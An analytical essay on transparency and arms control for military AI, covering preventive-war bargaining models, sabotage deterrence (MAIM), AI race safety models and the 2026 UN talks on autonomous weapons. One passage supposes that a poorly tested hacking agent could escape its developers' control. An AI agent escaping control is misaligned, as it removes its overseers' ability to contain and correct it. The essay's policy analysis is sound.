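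Sharing only the test results would reveal less but would still be risky. If the results showed that the program works well in deep, quiet water and badly near busy shipping lanes, the rival would send its submarines along those lanes. The navy could hide this weakness by reporting only an average across all conditions, but then the rival could not tell whether its own patrol areas were safe.

Honestly disclosing a good result could also increase danger, even while reducing misunderstanding. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident countries are that they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely they are to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. If so, proof of an excellent search program might lead a rival to take more of those risks by lowering that confidence.

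A trusted third party might run the program and report only whether it passed an agreed mark. Shoker and colleagues note that other industries use third parties, encryption and access controls when companies share incident information. To test the search program, the third party would still need realistic recordings of submarines, and it would attract spies from both sides.

Coe and Vaynman wrote about agreements that limit weapons. In a data exchange without limits, states get less in return for exposing themselves, because their rivals do not have to stop building anything. But they also need less precise information, since nobody has to prove that a navy has stayed below a ceiling. A rough indication that a navy has put the program on 20 vessels, not 200, may be enough to correct a wild overestimate.

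Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that the severity of this tradeoff depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in a state's armed forces and economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses are hard to tell apart, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is deeply embedded. The search program has both problems. It resembles civilian software for analysing sound, and it works through the navy's network of sensors, so an inspector who traced its data to the source would learn where the microphones are.

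Katzke and Futerman answer in *The Manhattan Trap* that states can reduce the exposure by keeping the computers that train their most advanced models at separate sites from those that run military AI. Inspectors could then visit the training sites without seeing the military ones. They add that rivals can already spot very large data centres by satellite, so confirming that one exists reveals nothing new. They also think verification could work even if it were far from perfect, because a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that both sides would want to avoid it.

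This reply concerns projects to build superintelligence, which would need huge sites and would have no role in the economy while under development. They consider arms control unlikely to succeed for AI in general and suggest that states deal with narrow military systems in separate agreements. A visit to a large training site might reveal nothing about the search program, since the navy could run it in another building.

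Separation could still help with parts of a declaration. The navy could disconnect one uncrewed vessel from the seabed network and load it with recordings from a harmless stretch of water. Foreign officers could then go on board, look at the sensors and watch how an operator confirms or rejects each alarm, without learning where the microphones are. However, they could not know whether the navy's other vessels carry the same version of the program.

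## Whether knowing a rival's strength removes the danger of a decisive lead

If a data exchange worked perfectly, each state would know what its rival's military AI could do today and would be able to do next year. Wars that begin with a misjudgement would become less likely. But the exchange would not stop a state from falling far behind, and a state that learned this was about to happen might decide that its best chance was to fight at once.

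### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of two states that dispute $100 and would each lose $20 by going to war. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from a war ($50 minus the cost), so both gain from any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might fail to find such a split.

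One is that each state knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't. If both believe they are certain to win, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. They could compare what they know, but each has reasons to mislead the other. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, and a strong one may hide a capability that would lose its value if the enemy prepared for it. Fearon shows that announcements don't help when a state loses nothing by making them, because it would announce whatever served it best, true or not, and its rival would learn nothing. Steps that are hard to fake, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance, are more convincing. A state loses little by making a declaration about AI that nobody can check, so its rival would learn little from it.

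A commitment problem can lead to war even when both sides know all the facts. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, so that its rival has no reason to attack now. But no court can hold it to that promise, and once it is stronger it will have good reason to ask for more. Fearon points out that the declining rival may fight because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime, even if it does not expect an invasion.

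In 1914, for example, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans at Austria's expense. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint there, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both problems to states developing superintelligence and puts more weight on the commitment problem.

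### A worked example

State A is developing a narrow AI system that finds submarines. State B, which relies on submarines for its nuclear deterrent, has nothing similar. They dispute something worth 1 in every period to whoever controls all of it. A war would settle the dispute for good, with the winner taking everything from then on. The example needs four numbers:

- p = 0.5 is B's chance of winning a war today
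- p′ is B's chance from the next period on, once A's system works
- c = 0.1 is what a war costs B in each period
- d = 0.9 is how much B values the next period compared with this one.

The results below are averages per period, in which earlier periods count for more. If B attacks today, it can expect p − c, or 0.40. If B waits, the most A can do for it now is to let it have everything in dispute for this period, which carries a weight of 1 − d, or 0.1. From the next period on, A will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves B with p′ − c. B therefore attacks today if

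p − c > (1 − d) + d(p′ − c).

This is Fearon's condition for preventive war, rewritten in terms of B's chances and with the cost of war spread over all later periods.

If A's system cuts B's chance of winning to 0.2, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 to B. Attacking now is worth 0.40, so B attacks, even though neither side has misread anything. A would hand over everything in dispute today to avoid the war, but B refuses because A can't commit to how it will act later.

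If a cap limits A's system so that B's chance falls only to 0.45, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415, slightly more than 0.40, and B stays at peace. B does so as long as p′ is above about 0.433. The cap can therefore leave the two sides unequal, but on these numbers it can't let B's chance fall by more than about seven percentage points.

Such a cap may also suit A, which would otherwise face an attack while it is still relatively weak. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. He sees an old form of this in European diplomacy, where states that won territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains.

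Whether disclosure helps depends on what B believed before and on what it learns. The table assumes that B fully believes what A discloses.

| B's belief about p′ | True p′ | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | B attacks | B attacks |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | B attacks by mistake | Peace |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | B waits, then loses most of what is in dispute | B attacks |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | Peace | Peace |

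Disclosure prevents a war when B wrongly fears that it will soon be helpless. Supporters of confidence-building measures have this case in mind, and it may be common with AI, since companies and governments often exaggerate what their systems can do. However, if B wrongly expects the change to be small, disclosure causes a war. B is better off for knowing, because it gets 0.40 by fighting and only 0.19 by waiting, but everyone else faces a war, possibly between nuclear powers, that would not have happened if B had not known.

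Governments are more often unsure than certain. Suppose B thinks p′ will be either 0.45 or 0.2 and will learn which in the next period. B attacks today if it thinks the chance of the lower figure is greater than one in 15. A would claim 0.45 in either case, so its word alone won't bring B's estimate of that chance below the threshold, and the evidence that would do so may expose A's secrets.

B could tolerate more doubt about compliance under a tighter cap. If the cap kept B's chances at 0.5, B would stay at peace until it put the risk of cheating above 22%. A strict limit could therefore work with weaker inspections than a generous one, which matters because military AI is hard to inspect.

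### What the example assumes

The example treats each state as a single rational actor that cares only about the average result. It assumes that power shifts once, at a known time, and that B can't do anything about the shift except fight. It also assumes that the cap holds, but a cap is itself a promise. It solves the commitment problem only if breaking it is slow and visible enough for B to respond.

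The example also assumes that A will drive the hardest possible bargain later. This assumption matters less for a large shift. If war also costs A 0.1 per period, and A lets B keep everything they both save by not fighting, waiting is worth 0.37 to B when p′ is 0.2, which is still less than 0.40. For smaller shifts, A's generosity would matter a good deal because it would lower the turning point from 0.433 to about 0.233. But B would have to trust A to be generous once A no longer needed to be.

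The cost of war makes a bigger difference. If p′ is 0.2 but war costs B more than 0.4 per period, B would rather let A take everything from tomorrow on than fight today. A nuclear war would probably cost more than that, which is a reason to expect peace between the United States and China even if one of them were pulling far ahead. But the stronger state would then get whatever it wanted, which is what a decisive strategic advantage means, so A may still dominate B even when the condition implies that B won't attack.

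Another assumption is that somebody knows p′, but with AI perhaps nobody does, including A. Rendall and colleagues expect different parties to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, and warn that two states could go to war, each believing its chances were good. In Fearon's account, fully rational governments with the same information would agree on the odds, and remaining disagreements come from the difficulty of analysing a complex world. Two navies could exchange all their test results for a new search program and still disagree about what it would do in a war. Sharing data can't correct this kind of disagreement, although joint exercises or talks between analysts might narrow it.

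### Large and rapid shifts

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a more general version of the argument. Two parties divide a stream of benefits, either can use force to secure a share, and force destroys part of what they are dividing. Powell finds that bargaining must fail if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus the sum of what each side could secure by force. The rising side can't credibly promise to accept less in future than it could take by fighting, which limits what it can offer now. If the declining side can get more by attacking than the rising side can offer, it attacks.

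The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. In the worked example, B attacks if its chance of winning drops from 0.5 to 0.2 in one step. If the same drop happens in five steps of 0.06, B never attacks, because at each step A can concede enough today to make up for the slightly worse terms B will get tomorrow. B still ends up as weak as it would have after the sudden drop. Slower progress in military AI would therefore make preventive war less likely, but it would prevent dominance only if the weaker state used the extra time.

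Fearon also considers first-strike advantages, and Powell shows that they work in a similar way. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, so power shifts against it. If striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war, no peaceful bargain is stable. With costs of 0.1 on each side, an advantage of more than 0.2 would be enough. Secret access to a rival's command networks could give such an advantage, because it works best against an unprepared opponent. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, since leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. He thinks they make other causes more dangerous by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

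In Powell's main historical case, Britain became readier to fight as it learned more about Germany, which is a warning against expecting too much from better information. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it made growing concessions in the hope of satisfying him. It became more certain of his aims after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could not "see any way of accommodating" Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east.

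Powell considers the reply that poor information could still have caused the war, because Germany may have doubted that Britain would fight for Poland after giving way over Czechoslovakia. But Powell finds it much harder to explain Germany's all-out air offensive against Britain in the summer of 1940 this way, because by then Germany could hardly doubt British resolve.

It is less clear how often power shifts by as much as the theory requires. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, acknowledges that a shift larger than the bargaining surplus may look implausible, because a state losing ground can usually spend more on its forces. Few narrow military systems would cause such a shift between nuclear powers, though a program that suddenly exposed missile submarines might. The best argument for transparency follows from Powell's point, since a state can spend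 more to counter a threat only if it learns of the threat in time.

### When a warning comes early enough

The worked example gave B no way to improve p′, but in practice a state that knows what is coming can build its own version of the system, look for allies, or develop defences. If B learned of A's search program early and developed decoys that brought its chance of winning back to 0.5, waiting would be worth 0.46. B would prefer waiting to attacking as long as the decoys cost it less than 0.06 per period. This would avoid both war and a decisive lead without a cap.

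Knowing a rival's strength removes the danger if the warning leaves enough time to respond. Suppose A needs 18 months to build its program and B needs nine months to get decoys to sea. If they exchanged information once a year, B would hear about the program up to 12 months after work started, leaving it six to 18 months to respond. If A was equally likely to start at any time of year, B would hear in time in about three cases out of four. A quarterly exchange would leave B at least 15 months, which is enough. But if better coding tools let A finish in eight months, B would be too late even if A announced the project on its first day.

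B's response time varies widely between kinds of AI. B can repair a software flaw within days of learning exactly what it is. Decoys and new patrol routes might take months or a few years, and new submarines take about a decade.

When a rival needs a long time to respond, early disclosure of plans is much more useful than accurate disclosure of results. By the time a navy can report how well its program performs, the program probably works, and the rival learns this too late to respond. A report that a navy has begun to lay microphones or has tripled the project's budget is vaguer, but it comes while the rival can still react. States would probably also be more willing to share plans than test results, though plans are easier to abandon or misdescribe.

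*The Manhattan Trap* supports part of this argument in its discussion of superintelligence. If military capability improved gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep rough parity, so the leader would gain a decisive advantage only if nobody interfered. Katzke and Futerman add that a state can race for such an advantage without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can win. Transparency would remove the first two conditions, so it would preserve peace mainly where the weaker state learned that it still had a chance to catch up.

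The stronger state might also share technology with its rival. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes work by Stafford and Trager, who modelled information-sharing agreements on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They found that the leader in a technology race may gain by sharing some of its technology if the follower agrees to leave the race, provided the two aren't too close in capability. This resembles the compensation Fearon describes, but it goes well beyond confidence-building, since the follower gives up a capability and the leader gives up part of its lead.

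Responses can fail because they cost too much, as well as because they come too late. Powell quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower worried that the cost of paying for deterrence indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the United States might then have a duty to start a war at the most favourable moment. The United States knew that Soviet power was growing and considered attacking, but instead both sides paid for deterrence for decades. The case shows that a government can expect a dangerous shift in power, have time to consider it, and still choose peace, although an attack would have brought heavy losses even in 1953.

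### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states could stop a rival's project without matching it. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. In their view, every major power would know this, so none would push ahead. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

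In the worked example, a credible threat of sabotage would serve the same purpose as a cap. B would damage any project of A's that was about to push p′ below 0.433, and A, expecting this, wouldn't let a project get that far. Transparency matters here because B has to know about a project to threaten it. B is also less likely to attack a harmless project by mistake if it can see that the project is harmless.

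*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three precedents for sabotage: Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. They are weak evidence for MAIM, because in all three cases the attackers were much stronger than the target. North Korea also has nuclear weapons today, so the sabotage there delayed the programme at most. The report expresses considerable uncertainty about how likely and how stable a regime based on sabotage would be. It also notes that nuclear deterrence, the precedent for MAIM, needed deliberate support, including the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a binding cap on missile defences so that neither side could escape retaliation.

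*Against racing to AGI* objects that if states learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining way to threaten them. A government that saw a rival's project nearing completion would then have to choose between accepting it and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that some governments might take the risk, because they could persuade themselves that a limited conventional strike would lead only to a limited war.

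Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that a government would attack. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless activity, and policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. But they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were evidently improving itself rapidly. On this view, poor information currently protects the leading AI projects from attack. Better information would make the threat of sabotage more credible, which might stop a dangerous project early but might also start a war.

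In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of MAIM by repeating that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that threats of sabotage would therefore arise whether or not anyone recommended them, and that the task would be to find measures that keep the threats stable. This is a fair reply to people who object to sabotage as a policy. It is a weaker reply to those who doubt that sabotage would work, since states can feel threatened and still be unable to do much about it.

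In 43 sessions of a strategy game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024, players often behaved as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises what three facilitators saw. Players took the roles of governments and AI companies trying to develop transformative AI. They usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Spying was widespread, so the losers frequently knew in advance that the deployment was coming. Even when players had agreed to slow down, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common.

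The facilitators came to see an agreement guaranteeing that states keep their autonomy as critical to a good outcome. In Fearon's terms, the leader has to promise not to exploit its victory, which is the hardest promise to make believable. The games are only suggestive, because players risk nothing by ordering an air strike and the results are the recollections of people who ran the game.

Deterrence by sabotage is poorly suited to narrow AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarises the proposal as targeting data centres and the computing and energy infrastructure behind the most advanced training. Software that searches for submarines may need no such site and is easy to copy, so destroying one computer would achieve little. B might instead attack the microphones and patrol vessels, because it could find them.

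The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide their AI projects, which makes sabotage less effective. A government that expects attacks will not want to publish where its projects are, how far they have progressed or which suppliers they depend on.

### Knowledge and safety in an AI race

States can also harm themselves by racing, even if neither attacks the other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built an influential model of how careful the competitors in an AI race will be. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* as follows:

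Each of n teams has a capability, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding a disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

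Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compare three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and all capabilities are public.

When everything is public, the result depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than that margin, and it will do so if it still prefers winning at that safety level to losing. To prevent this, the leader lowers its own safety until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it, which happens when the leader's safety equals its margin divided by the level of enmity, e. With a margin of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If its margin is at least as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety.

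When no team knows any team's capability, every team chooses the same level of safety, which is the smaller of μ/(ne) and 1. The table compares the average chance of disaster for two teams under these two conditions.

| μ divided by e | No team knows any capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 42% |

Public knowledge of rivals' strength makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table. A leader that can see a rival just behind it knows that a small cut in safety will decide the race, so it makes the cut. For a team that can't see its rivals, the same cut would only slightly improve its odds. The effect disappears when the leader is far ahead, but across many possible races the close ones outweigh the others.

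Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later reached a more favourable conclusion. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* reports their finding that revealing capabilities publicly reduces risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners on safety can almost guarantee victory. The 2016 model is close to this exception, which helps reconcile the two results. In that model the team with the highest score always wins, so when capabilities are public, a team knows exactly how much safety it must sacrifice to win.

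Two hostile navies are certainly rivals, but cutting corners probably wouldn't guarantee victory for either. A navy that skipped tests might field its submarine-detection program a few months early and find that it mistook whales for submarines. In that case, public knowledge of each side's strength would be more likely to reduce the risk than to raise it. A race to build hacking agents could be different, because a poorly tested agent may still break into enough systems to be worth using, and may also escape its developers' control.

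In an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players took unsafe shortcuts largely in response to their position in the race and to what others did, and did not need a general taste for risk to do so. They were more careful when the risk to themselves was high, but unsafe behaviour could persist even then. The paper recommends transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to safe development, so that players feel less pressure to match each other's shortcuts.

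This seems right for information about safety. A state that can see its rival testing carefully has less reason to skip its own tests. Information about capability could have the opposite effect, because the weaker side learns that it is behind. If the finding applies to governments, exchanging information about testing methods would be safer than publicly ranking their systems by capability, but it would also give a state less warning that a rival was about to pull ahead.

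Bova and colleagues use the 2016 model to study a different remedy, in which companies promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing matters less when the winner has to share, so companies have less reason to neglect safety. If the winner must give away half its gains, and the companies consider the donations only 20% as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety in the earlier case, with a margin of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, would rise from 0.2 to 0.36. Bova and colleagues find that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. But they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to hold it to its promise. No such proceedings exist between states, so the remedy faces the commitment problem again.

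All these race models concern accidents during the development of a new technology. The 2016 model ends when one team wins, so it doesn't cover demands the winner could later make on the losers. In that model, a race is safest when the leader is so far ahead that it has no need to hurry, but this is the most dangerous case for a state worried about being dominated.

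## Whether voluntary measures lead to binding limits or replace them

When a rival's AI is about to shift the balance of power sharply, a cap can sometimes keep the peace where disclosure alone can't. No state is close to accepting a cap on submarine-finding software or hacking agents. It therefore matters whether confidence-building measures make such caps more or less likely later.

The step hypothesis is that voluntary measures make later limits more likely because officers get used to receiving inspectors, governments collect the data they need to negotiate ceilings, and a record of keeping small promises makes larger ones believable. The replacement hypothesis is that the measures make limits less likely because a government that has signed something can tell its voters and allies that it is dealing with the problem, and the pressure for anything stronger fades. The measures may also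 make no difference to limits.

If voluntary measures lead to binding limits, we would expect negotiators to reuse definitions, data or inspection rules from those measures, and limits to come sooner than in similar disputes without them. If voluntary measures replace binding limits, we would expect demand for limits to fall once a measure is in place, and governments to cite the measure as a reason not to negotiate.

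When a binding limit follows a confidence-building measure, the order alone is little evidence that the measure led to the limit. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the hotline went into service only after the signing, so using it can't have built the trust for the treaty. Both agreements owed a good deal to the Cuban missile crisis of the previous year.

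### From Stockholm to the CFE Treaty

The best case for the view that voluntary measures lead to binding limits is the CFE Treaty of November 1990, which followed the Stockholm Document by four years. Earlier talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact on limiting their forces in central Europe ran from 1973 to early 1989 and failed, partly because the two sides disagreed over how many troops the Warsaw Pact had. Western estimates were well over 100,000 higher than the Eastern figures. When the CFE talks opened in March 1989, officers from both alliances had been observing and inspecting each other's exercises for two years. Those talks took only 20 months.

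The Stockholm Document contributed less data to the CFE negotiations than this sequence suggests. The yearly exchange of information on forces began with the first Vienna Document, which states adopted two days before they signed the CFE Treaty. The negotiators worked from counts of both sides' forces that NATO had published in November 1988 and the Warsaw Pact in January 1989. Publishing these counts was also a transparency measure, but the Stockholm Document had not required it.

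Its more important contribution was probably inspection, which the Soviet Union had never accepted on its own soil. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went much further, with inspectors at missile bases and a factory gate, so by 1989 the principle was no longer in dispute. The CFE negotiators still had to write detailed rules for counting tanks, but they didn't have to spend years arguing over whether to allow inspections.

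Political change in Moscow explains more of the treaty on conventional forces than the confidence-building measures do. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw 10,000 tanks from Europe without asking for anything in return. In 1989 the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and several of their successors asked Soviet forces to leave. The Soviet Union was already giving up much of the numerical advantage that the treaty was meant to remove. The Helsinki measures had been in place for a decade before Gorbachev took power and had led to no limits on conventional forces. In the missile treaty of 1987, he also accepted binding limits on weapons that the Stockholm Document did not cover.

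Confidence-building measures in Europe made it easier to quickly write a verifiable treaty limiting forces once the will to do so existed, but they probably did not create that will. The speed was valuable because the opportunity was short. The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union both dissolved in 1991.

### Biological weapons: declarations instead of inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention has imposed a binding ban on an entire class of weapons since 1975, but its members lacked a way to check compliance. In 1986 they agreed to exchange yearly declarations on matters such as high-containment laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, and in 1991 they added vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. Because the ban was already binding, the question here is whether voluntary declarations led to binding verification or took its place.

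Participation in the Biological Weapons Convention's confidence-building measures has been poor. About 80 of 183 members, or roughly 45%, submitted a declaration in 2019, and the share did not pass half until the early 2020s. Declarations were also weak evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union took part from 1987 while running an enormous secret biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

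For the first 15 years, the declarations did not reduce the demand for verification. The 1991 conference that extended the forms also set up a group of experts to study verification, and formal negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. The draft protocol would have made declarations of important facilities compulsory and added visits and investigations. Negotiators had learned something from the voluntary forms about what to ask for and how badly a voluntary system worked.

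In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its delegation argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and pharmaceutical secrets. The same tradeoff between transparency and security makes military AI hard to inspect. At the end of 2001 Washington proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year. Members then settled for annual meetings of experts and did not set up another group with verification on its agenda until 2022.

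It is hard to find evidence that the declarations caused the protocol negotiations to fail, even though they have outlasted the protocol by 25 years. Satisfaction with the declarations was not why the United States rejected the protocol, and few governments could have been satisfied with them when most members were not submitting any. The declarations were all that remained after the negotiations failed. They may have made that failure easier to accept, since they gave the convention some activity to show each year.

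### Missile launches announced in advance

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation dates from November 2002. States that join it promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets beforehand and to describe their programmes once a year. They also promise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction, but the Code does not limit the number or range of missiles. Membership has grown from 93 states to more than 140. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined, and the Code does not cover cruise missiles.

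No general limit on missiles has followed in 24 years. Similarly, India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests under a bilateral agreement since 2005, but neither has accepted any ceiling on its missiles.

This counts against a strong version of the step hypothesis, in which habits of notification gradually turn into limits. It also gives little support to the replacement hypothesis, because there was hardly anything to replace. States were not close to a worldwide missile treaty in 2002, and the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that June. Launch notices are useful even without later limits, because they make a radar crew less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

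### What the experts agreed on autonomous weapons

The result is known in the older cases, but states are still choosing between a treaty and something weaker for autonomous weapons. They do so mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule.

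In 2023 the High Contracting Parties gave a group of government experts until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The phrase left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a declaration. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September 2026 meeting.

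The report describes which weapons it covers. An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Setting the target's characteristics in advance does not exempt a system. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the adoption that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Judging by this explanation, a weapon that chooses among all vehicles of a certain type would be covered, but one sent against a particular formation that officers had picked might not be.

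The text also requires control and human judgment so that attacks comply with the law of war, and it includes measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the group cut, partly at the insistence of Russia and the United States:

- references to the design and development of weapons
- ethical considerations
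- the need for systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

Many of the cuts came late. UNODA lists a revised draft circulated on 3 September, the day before adoption, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. France still found clear prohibitions in the final report, while Brazil thought the group had diluted them.

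A treaty based on these elements would be a partial cap, because it would set binding limits on what some weapons may do without a person. It would not cover the AI most likely to threaten a nuclear deterrent. A program that locates submarines but leaves the attack to a crew would fall outside the definition because it doesn't engage targets, and a tool for breaking into command networks probably would too.

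### The November conference

Before the review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the conference ran into Saturday morning and agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

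The experts will now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which covered only elements of an instrument, but it postpones the main decision. Any party can still block a treaty in 2028.

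Governments fall roughly into these groups:

| Position | States | What they said in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start negotiating now, in most cases on a binding treaty | Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama, South Africa and others | Another round of discussion would not settle the open issues |
| Binding rules, perhaps combined with political ones | Switzerland | The aim is still a legally binding instrument |
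| Not yet | Singapore, India | A treaty without the capable states would hardly work (Singapore); the experts need more time (India) |
| Continue expert work without committing to a treaty | United States, China | Voluntary exchanges would help (United States); any mandate must be acceptable to all (China) |
| No new limits | Russia, Türkiye | Existing law is enough (Russia); the talks should not lead to a binding instrument (Türkiye) |

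China and the United States kept their options most open at the September meeting. In November, however, the United States joined Russia and Israel in opposing binding rules, which around 100 countries supported, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Türkiye also stated for the record that the experts' text did not require anyone to share source code or training data. That would rule out the most direct way of verifying a limit on software.

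The American position is consistent with voluntary measures either leading to binding limits or replacing them. The US delegation proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons. It said this exchange would inform the drafting of an instrument and be "beneficial on its own" as a confidence-building measure. The exchange would be a step toward binding limits if it gave the drafters common terms and examples of workable rules, but it would be a replacement for them if the delegation argued in 2028 that it had made a treaty unnecessary.

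### Does the Political Declaration divert effort?

Campaigners for a treaty argue that the US-led Political Declaration draws effort away from it. They say governments have a limited number of officials who understand military AI, and the Declaration gave them working groups to attend and a text to endorse that required little of them. They say it also gave opponents of a treaty a respectable alternative to offer. Campaigners have documented other ways that states slow the talks. Stop Killer Robots (2024) accused a small number of states, most of them with an interest in developing autonomous weapons, of weakening a General Assembly resolution so that it would not start negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accuses some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

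Defenders of the Declaration can reply that it displaced no treaty, since the main military powers were not offering one. The history before 2023 supports them. Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018) reports that only 26 of 88 participating states backed a full ban in 2018, and that Russia, the United States, Japan and Israel did not. France and Germany instead proposed a political declaration on the human role, which also failed, although Russia was willing to accept it. At the next review conference, in December 2021, Russia, the United States and others again blocked negotiations. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the American delegation preferred a non-binding text. Washington launched its Declaration 14 months later. The Declaration thus grew out of American opposition to a treaty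 and can't have caused that opposition in the first place.

Support for a treaty has not faded since. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted more than 70 after the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined the call. By September there were 76. Seventy of these were parties to the CCW and could vote there, and they made up a majority of its members. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, though not all of them insisted on a treaty.

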